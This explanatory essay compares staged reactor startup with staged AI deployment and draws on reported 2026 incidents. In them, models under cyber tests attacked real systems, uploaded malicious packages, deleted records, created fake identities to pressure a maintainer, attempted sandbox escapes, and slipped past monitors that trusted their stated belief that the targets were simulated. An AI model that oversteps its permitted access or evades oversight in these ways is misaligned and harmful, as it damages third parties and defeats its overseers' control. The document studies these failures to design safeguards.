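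A federal bill that Anthropic drafted would give the government a narrower power. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore widen access at each stage unless the government stopped it in time. Outside evaluators of models would not need a licence, according to the same report. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would be rewritten.

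## Whether the reactor procedure can be carried over to AI

AI developers already widen access in steps. They could adopt the reactor procedure's requirements for each step: a measurable quantity to raise, written predictions, a tested shutdown, automatic limits just above the next level, named approvers and a way to return to a lower level. Much of the evidence on whether these requirements would work for AI comes from 2026, when several models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

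### The cyber tests of 2026

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Evaluators use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be to real networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three break-ins, and a fourth in August.

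All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's later assessment. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, then used credentials leaked by a system that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated |
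| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort the task | Treated them as part of the exercise |

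The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise, in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

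Anthropic's exercises broke the reactor rule against relying entirely on untested equipment, because their safety depended on a barrier to the internet that did not exist. A script that tried to open a public website from inside the test environment would have revealed this in seconds. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

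Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison found the models' attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the models had internet access and their safety filters were off.

### Choosing what to raise

Operators track a reactor's startup by its power, and the heat and much of the radioactive inventory rise with it. An AI developer could raise training compute, the number of users, the hours an agent works unchecked or the money it may spend in stages. Developers have not agreed on step sizes even for compute. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), OpenAI's policy in 2025 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every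 sixfold increase.

For an agent that handles money, a good candidate is the most it could lose before someone stops it:

L = N × c × t

The most that AI agents can spend before staff stop them is L = Nct, where N is the number of agents running at once, c is the most each can spend per hour, and t is the number of hours staff need to notice a problem and stop it. With 100 agents, 50 dollars an hour and two hours, L is 10,000 dollars. If the developer cuts t to 12 minutes, it can run 1,000 agents with the same L.

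Many harms can't be measured in money, though, and a single agent can cause them. Anthropic describes an agent in ordinary use that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, which required only permission to post text. A developer can reduce this risk by expanding one permission at a time, and by treating permission to publish or to contact strangers as a separate step even when there are few users. Hold points at boiling-water reactors also combine two measurements, power and water flow, but these describe the state of the core fairly well, and nobody has a similarly short list of measurements for an agent.

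### Predictions without a validated model

Before each step, a team could write down how often it expects the agent to make mistakes, run into a blocked action or ask for help. If the agent then runs into blocks three times as often as predicted, the team learns before anyone is hurt that it has misunderstood something. Such predictions should work best when the model and its tools stay the same and only the number of users grows, because the team can base its predictions on the previous step.

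Staged increases work much less well for a new AI model. Reactor engineers can use measurements at 50 percent power to calculate what will happen at 75 percent, with equations checked on other reactors. AI developers have no validated model that predicts when a new ability or unwanted behavior will appear. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that abilities can surprise even the developers and that progress may come in jumps. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave, because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

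Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that the task was impossible. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as intended, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

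A written acceptance criterion might not have changed that decision, because the tests could not distinguish a harmful change from chance variation. The NRC wants a detector's signal to be more than twice the noise before first criticality. An AI developer should likewise find out how large a change its tests can detect before relying on a passing result.

AI teams can still follow the rule from the EBR-II tests, which is to explain any difference between the prediction and the result before going on. They do not need a theory of intelligence to do this, provided that an error at the next step would do only limited harm.

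### Stopping an agent

Staff shut an agent down by cutting off its network, accounts and computing power. This works without the agent's cooperation as long as staff control the machines. AISI staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert.

But the unauthorized actions had begun three days before that alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic through an anonymity network. Shutting down an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. Like decay heat, these leftovers persist after shutdown, but no formula predicts how long they will matter.

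Automatic monitors can react faster than people. Anthropic ran the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product on the transcripts of three incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the internal model's. In limited replays, Mythos 5 often tried another route after a block.

A different monitor, which reviews work afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Because of the model's written reasoning, the monitor had classed the targets as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation lacks the independence that makes a reactor's high-flux trip work, since neutron detectors do not depend on what operators believe about the power level.

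Anthropic announced live blocking monitors in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and reports that they reliably catch such behavior. However, the company built them recently and tested them on incidents it already knew about. A drill would be better evidence. One team could plant forbidden actions in real work without telling the monitoring team, then measure how long every agent takes to stop, much as reactor staff time each control rod's fall.

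### Limits just above the next step

Software outside the model can limit an agent's spending, running time and access to websites. These limits can be set slightly above what the next step requires, as the high-flux trip is set slightly above the next power level. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar margin for dangerous abilities, requiring staff to report an ability well before it reaches the level that would halt development.

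Such limits work whatever the model's intentions. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly, and it now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

A cap does not restrict activity that it doesn't cover. A list of permitted websites, for example, might not have stopped Mythos 5's attacks, because the model used GitHub and PyPI, where coding agents normally work. The developer could require a person's approval for actions that outsiders cannot easily undo, such as publishing code, opening accounts or writing to strangers. This would slow the agent down, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

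Staff also have to test that the limits work. At a reactor, they compare the neutron detectors' readings with the measured heat. For an AI agent, before each step, they can run a script that attempts every forbidden action.

### Who approves the next step

Companies can easily copy the practice of naming the people who must give approval, because it requires no theory of how a model behaves. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a possible government-run AI project have a board with legal authority over new training runs and wider permissions. The project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

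An approver from outside the company still depends on the company for evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the cyber incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access, including permission to question employees.

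Reactor regulators also rely mostly on the licensee's data, but they have a legal right to inspect and, in some countries, to refuse the next step. Companies could give an outside approver both rights by contract, although a contract is easier to end than a law. Approvals should also lapse when the model changes, as the French regulator's do after a significant repair. Under such a rule, AISI would have had to reconsider internet access before it tested stronger models.

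### The way back down

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can reduce permissions, remove users or withdraw the model entirely, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models in June. Replacing the model with an older version is less reliable. Anthropic tested several models on simulated tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment:

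| Model | Share of runs with an attempted escape |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0 percent |

If a company found a fault in Mythos 5.1, going back to Sonnet 4.6 could make this problem much worse. It is safer to keep Mythos 5.1 and take away permissions.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and train them further, and nobody knows where all the copies are. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can warn people but cannot withdraw the model. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen.

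Open release lets more outsiders study the model and find its flaws, and the developer can first run it as a hosted service. But a year of hosted service with safeguards reveals little about altered copies without them. The reactor procedure offers no guidance for open release, because every stage of a startup assumes that the licensee can still insert the control rods. The developer would need to finish its tests before release, including tests of copies that experts have deliberately altered.

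### What 10,000 clean sessions show

Suppose an agent completes n independent sessions without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is about 300 failures in a million sessions. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean sessions. A single failure among the 10,000 raises the bound to about 470 in a million.

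Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original count of six bad runs among 141,006. At that average rate, about 43 per million, there is about a 65 percent chance that 10,000 runs would include no bad ones.

But the average is misleading because four of the six runs attacked the same organization in the same exercise. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The failure rate depends heavily on the task, so it can change when new users bring new tasks.

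Suppose an agent fails in 20 percent of sessions with an impossible task and never in others. If one test session in 2,000 has such a task, the overall failure rate is 100 per million sessions, and there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 sessions. If new customers then bring an impossible task in one session in 100, the same agent will fail in 2,000 sessions per million, almost seven times the bound.

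Adversaries weaken the result further because they search for failures, whereas nobody tries thousands of ways to make a reactor's relief valve stick. At a failure rate of 300 in a million, someone who makes 10,000 varied attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then repeat or share it.

The bound also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 600 in a million. Smaller sets of tests give weaker bounds. AISI has placed models in 297 scenarios where they act as research agents inside an AI company, and it advises caution partly because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehavior. A model that passed all 297 could still fail in 1 percent of similar scenarios.

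The same arithmetic limits reactor tests, but engineers compensate with calculations, inspections and backup systems. An AI developer can also add backup systems, but has much less information to base calculations on.

### Models that suspect a test

A reactor responds to a test as it would to an accident under the same physical conditions, but an AI model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. This makes test results hard to interpret, as AISI's replay of its own incident shows.

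During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so the model could not reach anyone.

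After about four edits on average, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that an attack would do harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

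Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected more often that it was in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it noticed the simulation too often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice tests. Both explanations could be right. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because an experimental version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training showed less biased reasoning.

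Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated and attacked them. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume this because so much of their training is in simulations. In the replay, a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct, so its attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, since models sometimes claim to be in a simulation during real use.

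Engineers can correct for a detector that always reads 3 percent low, but they can't add a simple margin for an error that sometimes makes a model look safer than it is and sometimes more dangerous. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test sessions without a failure, but suspects a test in 60 percent of them and never fails when it does. Only the other 4,000 sessions are evidence of its normal behavior, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 300 to 750 per million sessions.

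One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, in which models much less often consider that they may be in a test. The other is to observe an agent doing real work with very few permissions. This is closer to low-power reactor testing, where staff test the actual reactor, but an agent with few permissions has little opportunity to show what it would do with more.

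### Rivals who do not wait

A licensee that holds its reactor at 50 percent power loses money, but no competitor can make the plant obsolete in the meantime. Stix and colleagues argue that automated AI research could let the leading company pull further and further ahead. Four one-week holds would use up almost a third of a three-month lead.

A company can lose less from a delay if it continues its research while it holds back the release. But that moves activity into internal deployment, the stage with the least outside review. A common rule would work better, because each developer would know that its rivals also had to wait. American reactor companies already have this assurance, since they answer to the same regulator. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Without such an approach, short holds with a clear purpose are realistic,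 but a hold that could last for months would put a company under great pressure to decide that the evidence is good enough.

### Researchers for and against the comparison

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws four parallels to advanced AI and treats civil nuclear power as the most direct, because accidents in both fields could cause more damage than any company could pay for. It also cites research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance allowed people to overlook uncomfortable facts. Formal compliance with a checklist for AI could have the same effect.

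Some critics say that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, have centralized control and clear physical constraints. Proponents of the comparison reply that they are comparing AI with power stations. This answers only part of the criticism, because a power station also stays in one place and obeys physical limits that engineers can calculate.

Ziosi and colleagues list two proposals that adapt risk management methods from nuclear power and aviation. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) take from the NRC the principle that safety should not depend on any single layer of defense. For the details, they prefer cybersecurity, which has catalogs of attackers' methods. Startup testing has no such catalogs because it doesn't involve an attacker. Stix and colleagues also look outside nuclear power, to the rules for dangerous microbes and chemicals.

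Hastings-Woodhouse raises a deeper problem for any procedure based on trial and correction. If people lost control of an AI system more powerful than themselves, they might not get a second attempt. The reactor procedure depends on the first failures being small enough to learn from. That is plausible for an agent that orders office supplies, but nobody has shown that it holds for a system that could resist being shut down.

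### A ladder for one agent

One example is an agent that orders supplies for small companies and emails their suppliers. A serious failure means that the agent places an order outside its authority, tries to deceive someone or tries to get around a limit. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | What the agent may do | Criterion for the next step | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits only | Nothing; a script without an AI model attempts every forbidden action | All attempts blocked, all access cut within 60 seconds | Head of security |
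| 2. Simulation | Handle invented orders, including impossible ones | No serious failure in 3,000 sessions, results within the predicted range | Safety officer outside the product team |
| 3. Drafts | Propose real orders and emails, which employees check and send | No serious failure in 3,000 sessions | The same officer |
| 4. Employees | Place cancellable orders of up to 50 dollars with approved suppliers, for 100 employees | No serious failure in 10,000 sessions | The officer and an outside reviewer who can refuse |
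| 5. First customers | Place orders of up to 200 dollars, for 1,000 customers | No serious failure in 30,000 sessions | The same two people |
| 6. Wider release | The same, for 10,000 customers | Continued monitoring; a new approval every 90 days | The same two people |

Before each increase, the approvers work out how many failures could occur at the next step, given the results so far. After 10,000 clean sessions at step 4, the upper bound on the failure rate is 300 in a million, so the 30,000 sessions at step 5 could include nine failures. If the spending limit caps the direct loss from each failure at 200 dollars, the total would be at most 1,800 dollars. If those sessions are also clean, the bound falls to 100 in a million, and the first 300,000 sessions at step 6 could include 30 failures, with a direct loss of up to 6,000 dollars. These risks are acceptable because of the spending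 limit, and the test results alone would not be enough to justify them.

The payment system also needs an automatic cutoff. If the team predicts peak spending of 1,000 dollars an hour at step 5, it could set the cutoff at 1,200. Spending just below that level would not trigger the cutoff, so if staff need two hours to notice and stop a problem, the approvers have to accept a possible loss of about 2,400 dollars. A reactor licensee similarly checks the fuel up to the trip setting.

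After one serious failure, every agent returns to the drafts stage until staff understand the cause, and the count of clean sessions restarts at zero. An agent also returns to the drafts stage when it gets a new model or tool. If minor errors exceed the predicted range, the agent stays at its current step until someone explains them. Any employee can stop the agents. The monitors judge actions without seeing the model's explanation.

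Steps 3 to 5 take 42 days at 250 sessions a day for drafts, 500 for employees and 3,000 for the first customers. Most companies could survive a delay of that length.

The power levels at which new reactors pause for testing are based on decades of experience with similar plants, but nobody knows whether a tenfold increase in customers is a cautious step for this agent. Later customers may make stranger requests than the first thousand, and some may try to trick the agent. It may also behave differently when it is writing drafts and can see that an employee will check them.

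Repeated attempts can make a pass meaningless. An agent that fails 300 times in a million has a 5 percent chance of passing step 4. If the team makes ten changes that don't lower the failure rate and repeats the test after each one, the chance of at least one pass is about 40 percent. The approvers therefore need to know about every attempt.

The emails are the hardest part to limit. A spending cap doesn't prevent a message that insults a supplier, reveals a customer's plans or persuades someone to install malicious software. The developer could restrict the agent to fixed templates, which would make it safer but much less useful. Otherwise the developer has to guess how much harm a single message could do.
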